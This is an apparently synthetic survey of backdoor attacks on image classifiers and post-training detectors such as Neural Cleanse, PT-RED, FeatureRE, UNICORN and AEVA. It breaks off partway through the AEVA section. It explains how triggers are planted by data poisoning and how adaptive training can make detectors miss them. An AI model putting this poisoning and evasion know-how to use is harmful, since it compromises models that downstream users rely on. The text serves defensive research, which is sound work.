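# Detecting backdoors of unknown form in trained classifiers from their output scores

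## Backdoored classifiers and how they are checked after training

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as handwritten digits or traffic signs. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which have many numerical weights that are adjusted during training on labelled examples. Training takes data, hardware and time, so many people download a trained network from an online repository instead. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network assign any picture with a particular pattern or transformation, called the trigger, to a class that an attacker chose. The network still classifies ordinary pictures correctly.

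Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described one of the earliest attacks of this kind in *BadNets*. They trained a classifier of US traffic signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a small yellow square was on it. When they photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, the network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. Someone who downloads such a network has its weights and perhaps some pictures of their own. Post-training detection means trying to decide from these whether the network contains a backdoor.

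### Logits, probabilities and margins

Suppose a classifier labels pictures as cat, dog or bird. For a given picture, its last layer computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The logits here are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for bird. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three. The powers are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and their sum is 171.2. The rounded probabilities are therefore 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the classifier answers "cat".

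The margin of a class is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. Here cat has a margin of 5 − 3 = 2, dog has 3 − 5 = −2 and bird has 1 − 5 = −4. Only the winning class can have a positive margin.

Margins preserve differences that nearly disappear when logits are converted to probabilities. If the cat logit rises from 5 to 13, the margin becomes 10 and the probability 0.99995. If it rises to 23, the margin doubles to 20, but the probability increases by less than 0.00005. This is a good reason to look for backdoors in the logits. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector that does this by comparing the largest margin each class can reach.

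### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The usual method is data poisoning, which requires only the ability to put examples into the training set. The attacker chooses a trigger, one or more source classes, and the target class that the network should assign to source-class pictures carrying the trigger. The attacker then puts the trigger on some pictures from the source classes, changes their labels to the target class, and inserts them into the training set, either as additional examples or in place of the originals. Whoever trains the network then runs the ordinary procedure, which reduces the error on all examples, including the poisoned ones.

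A poisoned picture of a 7 with the label 4 still looks like a 7, so judging by the digit's shape gives an answer that training counts as wrong. The trigger appears in all the poisoned pictures and predicts the label 4, so the network learns to let the trigger override the shape. Once the network is in use, the attacker puts the same trigger on a new picture, and the network outputs the target class.

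The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or inserted. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers most often used rates of 1% and 5%. Attacks can succeed at much lower rates. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face recognition system with a training set of around 600,000 pictures. About 50 poisoned pictures, less than 0.01% of the set, made the system accept over 90% of faces carrying the trigger as the person the attacker wanted to impersonate.

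Some more powerful attackers control the whole training process, and *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) also lists attacks that modify a network's parameters during distribution, after honest training. The recipient cannot see which of these happened, but the difference matters for detection because a detector that relies on a side effect of poisoned training may miss a backdoor written directly into the weights.

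### Kinds of trigger

The embedding function inserts a trigger into a picture. Wang and colleagues consider three common forms in their main MM-BD experiments. In the formulas below, x is the clean picture as an array of pixel values, x′ is the triggered picture, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

- Additive: x′ = clip(x + v). The attacker adds a faint pattern v, and clipping keeps every pixel within its permitted range.
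- Patch: x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u. The mask m is 1 where the trigger sits and 0 elsewhere, so the pattern u replaces the picture inside the mask and leaves the rest alone.
- Blended: x′ = (1 − α·m) ⊙ x + α·m ⊙ u. Inside the mask, the picture and the pattern mix in proportions that the number α, between 0 and 1, determines.

A pixel with the value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255 becomes 103 under an additive trigger with v = 3, and 255 under a white patch. Blending in the same white at α = 0.2 gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131. When α = 1, the blended formula becomes the patch formula. The attacker can use a different α in training than in the attack. Chen and colleagues blended a pair of sunglasses into the training faces at α = 0.2, where a human inspector would have trouble noticing them, and used the fully visible sunglasses for the attack.

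Triggers can vary a good deal even within one formula. An additive pattern can shift every pixel slightly or a handful of pixels more strongly. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) tested patterns ranging from a single pixel to the whole image.

A warped trigger distorts a picture without adding content to it. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) lay a coarse grid over the picture, shift its points by small random amounts, and interpolate between them to get a smooth distortion. They apply the same distortion to every picture they poison. In their test, human inspectors judged warped pictures to be clean 38.6% of the time, compared with 8.7% for pictures with a patch. But their first networks learned tiny pixel artefacts of the warping procedure instead of the warp, and an existing detector caught them. Nguyen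 and Tran therefore added training pictures with other, randomly altered warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp would activate the backdoor.

With sample-specific triggers, each picture gets a different pattern. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, train an encoder network to hide a short text, such as the name of the target class, in a picture as faint noise. The same text produces different noise in different pictures. They designed the attack to evade defences that look for one pattern shared by all triggered pictures.

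In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds triggers only to pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves the labels correct, so an inspector who compares pictures with labels finds no mistake. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that simply adding the trigger fails, since even with 25% poisoning the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one target class. A network can learn to classify a clear picture of a bird from the bird itself, without using the trigger. They therefore made the poisoned pictures harder to recognise, either by moving them slightly towards another class with a generative model or by adding small perturbations that mislead classifiers. The labels still looked right to a person, but the trigger was now easier for the network to learn than the features of the pictured object.

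New kinds of backdoor keep appearing. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes patch, blended, frequency, semantic and transformation triggers. It also classifies attacks separately by how the attacker labels the data and at which stage they insert the backdoor.

### Which classes an attack connects

Attacks also differ in their source and target classes. In a single-source (or one-to-one) attack, the trigger makes the classifier label pictures of one class as another, such as stop signs as speed limit signs. In an all-to-one attack, the trigger makes it label pictures from every other class as a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, every class has its own target. For example, Gu and colleagues trained a network to classify a handwritten digit i as i + 1 when the trigger was present.

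*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) covers all of these attacks with one definition. An attack consists of an embedding function and a set of (source, target) pairs, in which source and target always differ and no source has two targets. For ten classes, this allows ten all-to-one attacks and 90 one-to-one attacks. If any number of sources may each have any target, each class can be left alone or sent to one of nine others. Excluding the case where every class is left alone, this gives 10¹⁰ − 1 possible arrangements, or nearly ten billion.

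Tests that look for one unusual class depend on which classes an attack targets. An all-to-one or single-source attack has one target, so the other classes can serve as a comparison, but an all-to-all attack targets every class and leaves none untouched to compare against. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues explicitly assume that most classes are uninfected, on the grounds that planting many backdoors in one model raises the attacker's risk of discovery.

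### Measuring attacks and detectors

Two numbers describe how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered source-class pictures that it assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues exclude pictures that already belonged to the target class. If these were included, a perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would score 10% with ten equally common classes. For a single-source attack, the rate should cover only that source class, since pictures from classes the attacker did not mean to affect would dilute it.

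A detector's true positive rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. For MM-BD, Wang and colleagues use a stricter measure called detection accuracy, which counts a backdoored model as detected only if the detector flags it and identifies the right target class. Suppose researchers train 30 backdoored and 30 clean models, and a detector flags 27 of the backdoored ones, identifies the right target class in 25 of those, and flags three clean ones. Its true positive rate is 90%, its detection accuracy on backdoored models is 83%, and its false positive rate is 10%.

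A false positive rate of 10% can mean that most flagged models are clean. If 10 of the 1,000 models in a repository had backdoors, this detector would flag nine of them, along with 99 clean models. Some false alarms also have a cause inside the model. Xiang and colleagues point out in *UMD* that a classifier nobody has tampered with can have an "intrinsic backdoor", a small pattern that happens to make it assign pictures of one class to another.

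The strength of the attack affects both sets of numbers. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) note in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* that a stronger attack may also be easier to detect. A detector's true positive rate therefore means little without the poisoning rate and attack success rate of the models it was tested on.

### What the defender has and lacks

The defender is the user of a classifier that has already been trained. They have the weights, so they can compute the logits for any input, including artificial ones that resemble no real picture, and follow gradients to find inputs that raise a chosen logit. They may also have a small set of clean, labelled pictures. Xiang and colleagues consider this a modest requirement and give the example of two databases of dog breeds, one used for training and the other available to the defender. MM-BD does not need clean pictures,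 which helps where they are rare or expensive.

The defender does not know whether an attack took place, and has no triggered picture or description of the trigger. The training set is also unavailable, because it is proprietary or, for an old system, lost. The defender has no clean classifier for the same task either, since a defender who had a trustworthy one would simply use it. With a few clean models, the defender could measure how their scores normally behave and set a threshold from that. Without them, the defender can only compare the suspect model's classes with each other, so many detectors use an unsupervised anomaly test, which flags a class for differing from the others.

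The detectors covered here only decide whether a model has a backdoor, before anyone relies on it. Other methods look for triggered pictures as they arrive. One of these, STRIP, lays other images over an incoming picture and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. Such methods work only once the attacker uses the trigger. A third group of methods removes the backdoor, usually by retraining the network on clean pictures or cutting out suspicious neurons, which can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the procedure that Xiang, Miller and Kesidis propose, the user discards a flagged model and certifies an unflagged one for use. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on Neural Cleanse, argue that a replacement can be hard to find for an uncommon task, which leaves removal as the only option.

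### Why ordinary testing fails

Measuring a classifier's accuracy on test pictures detects older forms of data poisoning, which were meant to ruin it. A backdoor attacker wants the classifier to be accurate, because people will not use one that performs badly.

Gu and colleagues trained a digit classifier for each of the 90 one-to-one attacks, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and in some cases it was 0.05 points lower. On triggered digits, the networks gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time. The backdoored traffic sign classifiers had an average clean accuracy between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the trigger, compared with 90.0% for the version without a backdoor. But a user who didn't have that version for comparison would have no reason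 to find 87% suspicious. The test set contains no triggers, so accuracy on it doesn't measure how the network responds to them.

Trying every possible input is not feasible. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with 256 levels, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. A search therefore needs some idea of what to look for. One approach, trigger inversion, assumes a form for the trigger, such as a patch, and looks for the smallest example that sends many pictures to one class. This assumption makes the search manageable but restricts it to triggers of that form. No small patch reproduces a warp that moves pixels all over the picture, so a detector that searches only for small patches can pass the model as clean however long it runs. Adding warps to the search would still not cover sample-specific noise or embedding functions that attackers invent later.

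## Neural Cleanse and PT-RED: reconstructing a trigger of an assumed kind

To invert a trigger, the defender takes some clean pictures, picks a class, and uses the network's gradients to find a change that makes the network assign those pictures to that class. Finding such a change proves little, because one exists for almost any class of any network. For example, pasting a photograph of a cat over the whole input makes the network classify every picture as a cat. The sign of a backdoor is a change much smaller than the other classes require, so the defender needs a way to search for small changes and measure them.

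### Neural Cleanse: the smallest mask for each class

Neural Cleanse treats a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. If a trigger sends any picture to class t, the smallest change that sends every picture to t is no larger than the trigger, which attackers keep small to avoid notice. For a class without a backdoor, the change has to overcome the real differences between classes, such as trucks and birds, so Wang and colleagues expect it to be much larger.

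They describe the unknown trigger by a mask m and a pattern u, which turn a clean picture x into x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u. This is the patch formula again, except that the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can adjust it gradually. For each class t, the search solves this problem over the clean pictures:

minimise over m and u: ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the network f assigns t a high probability. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so it is 16 for a solid 4 by 4 square and 8 for the same square at half strength. The weight λ sets how much mask size counts. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the trigger still sends more than 99% of the clean pictures to t. After one search per class, an outlier test flags any class with an unusually small mask.

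The Neural Cleanse paper tests the method on six backdoored networks. Four had been trained on poisoned data to respond to a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognition networks from an earlier project, Trojan Attack, whose triggers were designed to excite particular neurons. The method flagged all six networks and none of the matching clean ones. But in one network that recognises 1,283 people, it also flagged 23 classes that had not been attacked. Checking that network took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours when the search stopped early for most classes.

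### PT-RED: the smallest added pattern for each pair of classes

Neural Cleanse looks for a single mask that works on pictures from all the other classes. If the attacker used one source class, the real trigger may have little effect on the rest, and there may be no small mask to find. The detector of Xiang and colleagues, which later papers call PT-RED, therefore runs a separate search for every pair of source class s and target class t. It looks for an additive pattern v:

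minimise d(v), subject to f(clip(x + v)) = t for at least a share π of the clean pictures x from class s

Here d(v) is usually the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, and π is 0.8. The share of pictures that switch class changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient. The search instead starts from v = 0 and takes steps that raise the average probability of t, stopping once 80% of the pictures have switched. It doesn't penalise size directly, but starting at zero and stopping early keeps v small enough in practice. A test on the sizes then checks whether any class pair has an unusually small pattern.

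With ten classes, PT-RED has 90 pairs to search, but each search uses pictures from only one class, so in theory it needs the same total computation as Neural Cleanse. In one set of experiments, PT-RED took an average of 698 seconds per network, compared with 912 for Neural Cleanse.

Xiang and colleagues compared PT-RED and Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, with 25 networks for each kind of attack. When the attack had one source class, PT-RED detected 92% of attacks that changed four pixels and 92% of those that added a faint chessboard over the whole picture. Neural Cleanse with its default penalty detected 36% and 16% respectively. When the chessboard attack used all nine other classes as sources, both methods detected every attack. On 25 clean networks, PT-RED raised no false alarms and Neural Cleanse raised four.

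### Why each search needs an embedding function

Improving a trigger by gradient descent requires computing the triggered picture and how the network's output changes with the trigger. This takes a formula with adjustable parts, which are m and u in Neural Cleanse and the pattern v in PT-RED. The formula also determines what counts as a small trigger. Neural Cleanse adds up the values of the mask, so a bright patch counts as no larger than a dull one of the same area. PT-RED adds up changes in pixel values, so a large change to a few pixels can count as larger than a faint change to all of them.

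For example, Neural Cleanse gives a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels a size of 9, which is small for a picture of 1,024 pixels. PT-RED has to produce the same patch by adding to the picture's colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, it must add 1 to each of the patch's 27 colour values to guarantee white on any background, which gives a norm of about 5.2. In one of Xiang and colleagues' experiments, the patterns found for pairs of classes *without* a backdoor had an average norm of only 1.24. The full patch would therefore look larger than a pattern that involves no backdoor, although the search may find a weaker version of the patch that still works. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for visible objects such as glasses on a face, and designed PT-RED for imperceptible triggers.

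### What a wrong guess costs

In the MM-BD paper, Wang and colleagues tested both detectors on the kinds of trigger each was designed for and on other kinds. They trained 30 CIFAR-10 networks for each attack and 30 clean ones. They reported detection accuracy, which counts a backdoored network as detected only if the detector also identifies the right target class.

A third detector, META, does not reconstruct a trigger. The defender trains many "shadow" networks, plants known backdoors in some of them, and trains a meta-classifier to distinguish the backdoored networks from the clean ones. The defender then runs this meta-classifier on the suspect network. The defender still has to guess at the trigger when deciding which backdoors to plant.

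| Networks tested (single-source / multi-source) | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | META |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 93.3% / 96.7% | 23.3% / 13.3% | 83.3% / 83.3% |
| Single-colour patch | 90.0% / 76.7% | 16.7% / 23.3% | 30.0% / 30.0% |
| Blended noisy patch | 36.7% / 33.3% | 46.7% / 63.3% | 76.7% / 86.7% |
| One-pixel additive | 56.7% / 36.7% | 93.3% / 100% | 10.0% / 6.7% |
| Chessboard additive | 66.7% / 100% | 100% / 96.7% | 76.7% / 60.0% |
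| Clean networks passed | 56.7% | 76.7% | 73.3% |

Neural Cleanse and PT-RED have nearly opposite results on BadNets patches and single added pixels. Each group has 30 networks, so one network accounts for 3.3 percentage points, and a few unusual networks can't explain gaps of 40 to 80 points. The number of source classes hardly affected Neural Cleanse's results on BadNets patches, although it had trouble with single-source attacks in the PT-RED experiments. One possible reason is that a trigger trained on one source class often makes the network assign pictures from other classes to the target too, as Xiang and colleagues found.

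Neural Cleanse detected every multi-source attack that used the chessboard trigger, although it was not built for that kind of trigger. A plausible explanation is that its mask can take fractional values. The chessboard in the PT-RED experiments changes each affected colour value by about 0.005. Blending 1% white into every second pixel changes a mid-grey picture by about the same amount, and the mask values then add up to only about 5, compared with 9 for a solid 3 by 3 patch. The formula can therefore approximate some triggers outside its intended family. Neural Cleanse detected only about a third of the attacks that used blended patches, even though its formula can reproduce those patches exactly, so having the right formula does not guarantee that the search or the outlier test will succeed.

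META did well on BadNets and blended patches but almost always missed single added pixels. It detected only 30% of attacks with a single-colour patch, even though Wang and colleagues class it as a detector designed for patches. Preparing META took 32 hours. Inspecting a network afterwards takes almost no time, but a new classification task requires new shadow networks.

The developers of a competing detector made this comparison, but they chose the alarm thresholds that best suited the older methods, and PT-RED was partly their own earlier work. The false alarms matter as much as the misses, since Neural Cleanse flagged 43.3% of the clean networks. Running several detectors together catches more kinds of trigger but also combines the detectors' false alarms. When Wang and colleagues paired PT-RED with ABS, an older detector that works well on several patch and blended attacks, the pair caught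 96.7% of multi-source BadNets attacks but passed only 66.7% of clean networks.

### Searching in the network's features

Xiang and colleagues had already tried to loosen the assumption by having the search add its pattern to a network's internal features instead of the picture's pixels. A network computes these features in successive layers before it picks a class. With the pattern added after the first convolutional layer, PT-RED detected patch attacks that the pixel version missed. It also detected a trigger that multiplied every second pixel by 1.02. Very different changes to a picture can have similar effects on its features, so the search depends less on how the attacker inserted the trigger.

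In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) develop this idea into a method called FeatureRE. They examined networks with six kinds of backdoor and found that triggered pictures gave similar values on the neurons most involved in the backdoor, whatever else the pictures contained. If those neurons have fixed values and all others can vary, the possible feature vectors form a flat surface, which they call a Trojan hyperplane. FeatureRE searches for this surface and for a transformation F that changes pictures so that their feature vectors lie on it.

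The method splits the network into a part A, which turns pictures into features, and a part B, which turns features into a class. The split comes after the last convolutional layer. FeatureRE then solves:

minimise over F and m: ℓ(t, B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ r))

Here a is the feature vector of a clean picture, m now selects neurons instead of pixels, and r holds the average values of those neurons on transformed pictures F(x). The search replaces the selected neurons' values with r and checks whether the network predicts t. F is a second neural network, so it can learn a warp or a colour filter as well as a patch. Three limits restrict the changes the search can find: F(x) must stay close to x, the selected neurons' values must vary little between transformed pictures, and by default the mask can cover at most 5% of the features.

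FeatureRE flags a network if the recovered features send more than 80% of the pictures to the target. Because this threshold is fixed, FeatureRE does not need unaffected classes for comparison, and it caught nine of ten all-to-all attacks. Across its main tests, it judged 93% of all networks, clean and backdoored, correctly. On CIFAR-10 it detected 18 of 20 networks with colour-filter triggers, 18 of 20 with WaNet's warps and 19 of 20 with sample-specific triggers. K-arm, a detector that searches for static pixel patterns, caught 0, 9 and 2 of these. In a separate test on warps, FeatureRE found 18 of 20 backdoored networks and flagged none of the 20 clean ones, while a meta-classifier found 16 and flagged four clean ones.

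The limits on F still involve a judgement about what a trigger looks like. When Wang and colleagues allowed larger changes to the picture, false alarms rose from one in 20 clean networks to three. A stricter limit produced no false alarms, but misses rose from one to two. An attacker can also target the method's central assumption. When Wang and colleagues trained networks with an extra penalty that mixed the backdoor's features with ordinary ones, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. Passing every network would score 50% if half were clean. The penalty also reduced the networks' clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack success rate from almost 100% to 93.7%.

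### Learning the transformation

Four of the same researchers later tried to recover the kind of trigger along with the trigger itself. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) observe that a complicated change to pixels can be a simple replacement in another representation of the picture. Their formula is x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ u). The function φ converts the picture to the other representation, the mask m and pattern u change part of it, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. UNICORN uses one neural network for φ and another for φ⁻¹, and optimises both along with m and u.

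A search this free could find a transformation unrelated to the backdoor, so UNICORN adds four constraints. Converting a picture to the new representation and back must nearly restore it, the mask can cover at most 10% of that representation, and the triggered picture must look like the original by a standard similarity score. The fourth constraint, which resembles FeatureRE's hyperplane, is that the features the trigger activates must produce the target class even when the other features come from different pictures. In one set of tests, the recovered triggers worked on 94.25% of pictures with this constraint and 64.56% without it.

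Across nine network designs and eight attacks, UNICORN's triggers succeeded on 95.60% of pictures on average. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, also highlights this result. UNICORN's advantage over Neural Cleanse was greatest for triggers other than patches. On CIFAR-10 networks with warp triggers, Neural Cleanse's triggers worked 61.90% of the time and UNICORN's 99.95%. For patches, the figures were 92.40% and 99.61%. These rates measure how well a recovered trigger works in a network known to have a backdoor, but not how often the same flexible search would find an equally effective trigger in a clean network.

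BTI-DBF begins with ordinary features, which the defender can study using clean pictures. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, first look for a mask m that separates these features from the rest. With g(x) as the features of picture x, y as its correct class and h as the remaining layers, the first step is:

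minimise over m: ℓ(y, h(g(x) ⊙ m)) − ℓ(y, h(g(x) ⊙ (1 − m)))

The first term rewards a mask for keeping the features the network needs to classify correctly, and the second rewards it for leaving out those that don't help. A generator then learns to alter pictures so that the ordinary features, which the mask keeps, stay almost the same while the others change as much as possible. The altered picture is the estimate of a picture containing the trigger.

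The separation can fail completely. *BAN* (2024) points out that the first step does not limit the size of the mask m, and that keeping more features tends to improve both terms. The mask can therefore become all ones, leaving no features on the backdoor side for the generator to change. *BAN* finds the mask in a different way.

Dense triggers are also hard to recover. In an example from *REFINE* (2025), BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch well, but its estimate of a blended trigger looked very different from the real one. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested BTI-DBF against a clean-label attack with a faint pattern across the whole picture. The network assigned the pictures BTI-DBF had altered almost evenly across the classes instead of to the target class. *Checkerboard* suggests that the pattern overlaps with ordinary picture content everywhere, so the method cannot isolate it. Searching in feature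 space removes the need to specify a patch, but it assumes that trigger and content are separable there.

### Does the recovered trigger have to be the attacker's?

A defender can detect a backdoor without finding the attacker's exact trigger. In Wang and colleagues' Neural Cleanse experiments, the triggers recovered from the four poisoned networks were in the right place and often a little smaller than the originals. For the digit classifier, the original trigger was a white square of size 16, and the recovered mask had size 12. In the two Trojan Attack networks, the recovered triggers were in the wrong place and looked different from the originals. One had a mask of size 311, compared with 3,481 for the original. They still worked and strongly activated the same neurons as the originals.

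PT-RED also tends to find the smallest version of a trigger. When Xiang and colleagues trained networks with a chessboard of norm 1.2, the search recovered chessboards with an average norm of about 0.1. For one four-pixel trigger, it mostly changed the area around one of the pixels. The outputs of backdoored networks often change slowly around triggered inputs. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* gives this as a reason why gradient searches work as well as they do. If inputs near the real trigger also activate the backdoor, a search does not have to find the exact trigger.

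Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, study how different such substitutes can be. They call a change an alternative trigger if it differs from the original in pixels but moves the network's features into the same region. They find that region using a "backdoor direction", the difference between the average features of clean and triggered pictures. They then alter a clean picture step by step to raise the probability of the target class and move the picture's features further in this direction, changing no pixel value by more than 32 out of 255. One CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor classified 99.78% of the resulting pictures as the target class, compared with 97.30% of pictures with the original patch.

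Removing the original trigger's effect often left these alternative triggers working. After repair with the method from *BAN*, the original triggers succeeded on 8 to 21% of CIFAR-10 pictures, but alternative triggers still succeeded on 74 to 87%. Alternative triggers often still worked even after the researchers retrained a network on pictures with the original trigger and correct labels. Removing a recovered trigger's effect is therefore poor evidence that a network is repaired, even when that trigger matches the attacker's.

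Abad and colleagues also conclude that detection is easier than people had assumed, since finding any change that activates the backdoor is enough. Their experiments support this less directly, because they computed the backdoor direction from the original trigger, which a defender does not have. They also fitted a new change to each picture, whereas Neural Cleanse and PT-RED need one pattern that works on many. Changes fitted to a single picture can also fool clean networks. In the same patch-backdoored setting, an ordinary attack of this kind reached the target on 98.18% of pictures with a quarter of the pixel budget and no information about the backdoor direction. Abad and colleagues leave the search for universal alternative triggers to future work.

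A substitute trigger helps an inversion-based detector only if it is also small by that detector's own measure. The one-pixel attacks that Neural Cleanse missed may well have had substitute patch triggers, but these would not have helped detect the attacks if their masks were as large as those for other classes.

Some recovered triggers come from intrinsic backdoors, which no attacker planted. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) gives an example from face recognition. If one person in a clean set of face pictures always wears the same unusual glasses, a network may learn to identify that person by the glasses, and it could then mistake anyone else wearing them for that person. Trigger inversion can recover the glasses as it would a planted trigger. An attacker could exploit either kind of backdoor, but recovering a trigger does not establish that anyone tampered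 with the network.

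## Noise-response analysis and AEVA: judging a model by its outputs

A defender can check whether a network has a backdoor by feeding it artificial inputs, called probes, and looking for unusual outputs, without reconstructing a trigger. Noise-response analysis and AEVA (adversarial extreme value analysis) both work this way, and neither needs the network's weights. Noise-response analysis uses random noise as its probes. AEVA improves each probe step by step, using only the class the network predicts.

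### Adding noise and watching the answers

Erichson, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-response Analysis for Rapid Detection of Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add random noise of increasing strength σ to pictures. At each strength they record which classes the network predicts and how confidently. They call the results titration curves, after the chemist's practice of adding a reagent in measured doses, and condense them into a score:

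T = (noisy pictures whose top class has a probability above γ) / (all noisy pictures)

Suppose the cut-off γ is 0.95 and the defender tests 1,000 noisy pictures. T is the fraction of pictures for which the network's confidence passes the cut-off, so 30 such pictures give a T of 0.03 and 900 give a T of 0.9. In the second case, the class the network predicts for most of the 900 is the suspected target.

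Heavy noise hides the features a network uses to recognise a truck or a bird, so a clean network should have little confidence in any class. A backdoored network may instead assign a growing number of noisy pictures to the target class, with high confidence. The trigger has to work on pictures of every kind, so training creates a route to the target class from all the others. Noise may push pictures along this route, because it weakens the evidence for the original class and may partly activate the features that respond to the trigger.

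The method needs the network's output probabilities but no gradients. It can also work without clean pictures, using pure white noise as input. Erichson and colleagues report that it takes seconds, while earlier detectors took hours. It requires no assumption about the trigger's shape, but the sink argument relies on the trigger being universal, meaning that it works on pictures from any class. A backdoor with a single source class redirects pictures from that class only, so there is less reason to expect the network to classify noise as the target class.

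The experiments covered 35 backdoored networks, with patch and watermark triggers, but only five clean ones, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags 45% of clean networks would still flag none of the five about one time in 20. Erichson and colleagues also chose the noise strength σ after seeing the curves, so the backdoored and clean networks may look better separated than new networks would.

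### Which backdoors attract noise

An experiment in *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) suggests the effect depends heavily on how much of the picture the trigger covers. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on triggers blended in at 10% strength, then added faint random noise to clean pictures, of magnitude 0.025 where pixel values go up to 1. The figures are averages over ten target classes.

| Area of the blended trigger | Clean pictures misclassified after adding noise |
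|---|---|
| Whole picture | 67.8% |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 6.42% |
| 4 by 4 pixels | 1.41% |
| 2 by 2 pixels | 0.24% |
| No backdoor | 0.2% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the result in the first row to the slope of the network's output. A faint trigger changes each pixel only slightly, yet it must move the target's probability from near 0 to near 1. The output must therefore change steeply around every clean picture, and random noise can set off the same change. They conclude that faint triggers covering the whole picture are impractical for attackers, because a simple noise test exposes them. But the same test barely distinguished the network with a 2 by 2 trigger from a clean one. Noise-response analysis uses much stronger noise as well, so these figures don't measure its performance directly.

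More recent experiments with strong noise count against the idea that the target class is generally a sink. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, tested ten backdoored networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Once the noise was strong enough to make the original picture irrelevant, the predictions did not concentrate on the backdoor's target. In another set of networks, strong input noise tended to push predictions into a single class. If noise can push a network's predictions into a class that is not the attacker's target, a high score T can be a false alarm or point to the wrong class.

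Ren and colleagues found the expected concentration when they added noise to the network's internal activations instead. Across five attacks and three network designs, most of the backdoored networks' predictions then fell into the target class, while clean networks' predictions stayed spread out. They attribute this difference from input noise to the early layers, which can turn noisy images into only some of the possible internal activations. The backdoor's region may therefore be large inside the network but hard to reach with noisy images. The effect was weaker in vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, where predictions spread out again at higher noise levels.

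These results show that a defender cannot assume the sink will appear. They do not refute the 2020 experiments, which used other networks and noise strengths.

### AEVA: gradients from decisions alone

Some classifiers run inside a device or on a company's server and return only a class name. *Black-Box Detection of Backdoor Attacks With Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced B3D, which detects backdoors by querying a classifier but needs the confidence score for each answer. AEVA needs only the predicted class, plus 40 clean pictures per class.

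Guo and colleagues start from the patch formula that Neural Cleanse uses and rewrite the triggered picture as x + μ − m ⊙ x, where μ = m ⊙ u is the patch on an otherwise empty picture. If the mask m covers few pixels, the last term matters little. They prove that dropping it changes the loss by at most a constant times the number of values in the mask. That leaves one unknown:

minimise over μ: ℓ(t, f(x + μ)) + λ · |μ|

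Here |μ| is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. An attacker solves the same problem to fool any classifier, backdoored or not, with a small change to one picture. Solving it requires a gradient, but the predicted class name usually stays the same when the picture changes slightly, so most queries give no information about how to change the picture.

AEVA avoids this problem by working at the boundary between two classes, where small changes do alter the predicted class. It mixes the picture x with a real picture from class t and adjusts the proportions until the network is close to switching its prediction to t. It then applies many small random changes to the mixture separately, weighting each change by +1 if the network predicts t and −1 if it doesn't. The average of the weighted changes estimates the direction of the gradient.

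For example, suppose a picture has only two pixels and lies on a boundary where raising the first pixel leads to class t. The four random changes are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The network classifies the picture as t after either of the first two changes, so those get a weight of +1 and the others get −1. The weighted average is (1, 0), which points towards raising the first pixel because the effects on the second cancel out. AEVA also subtracts the average weight from each weight to reduce random error. As the random changes shrink, the expected estimate points in the same direction as the true gradient.

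In the experiments, each gradient estimate used 200 random changes. Checking a ten-class network with 40 pictures per class involves 3,600 searches, since each of the ten possible targets has 360 pictures from other classes. Making one gradient estimate per search takes 720,000 queries in total, and each search needs several estimates.

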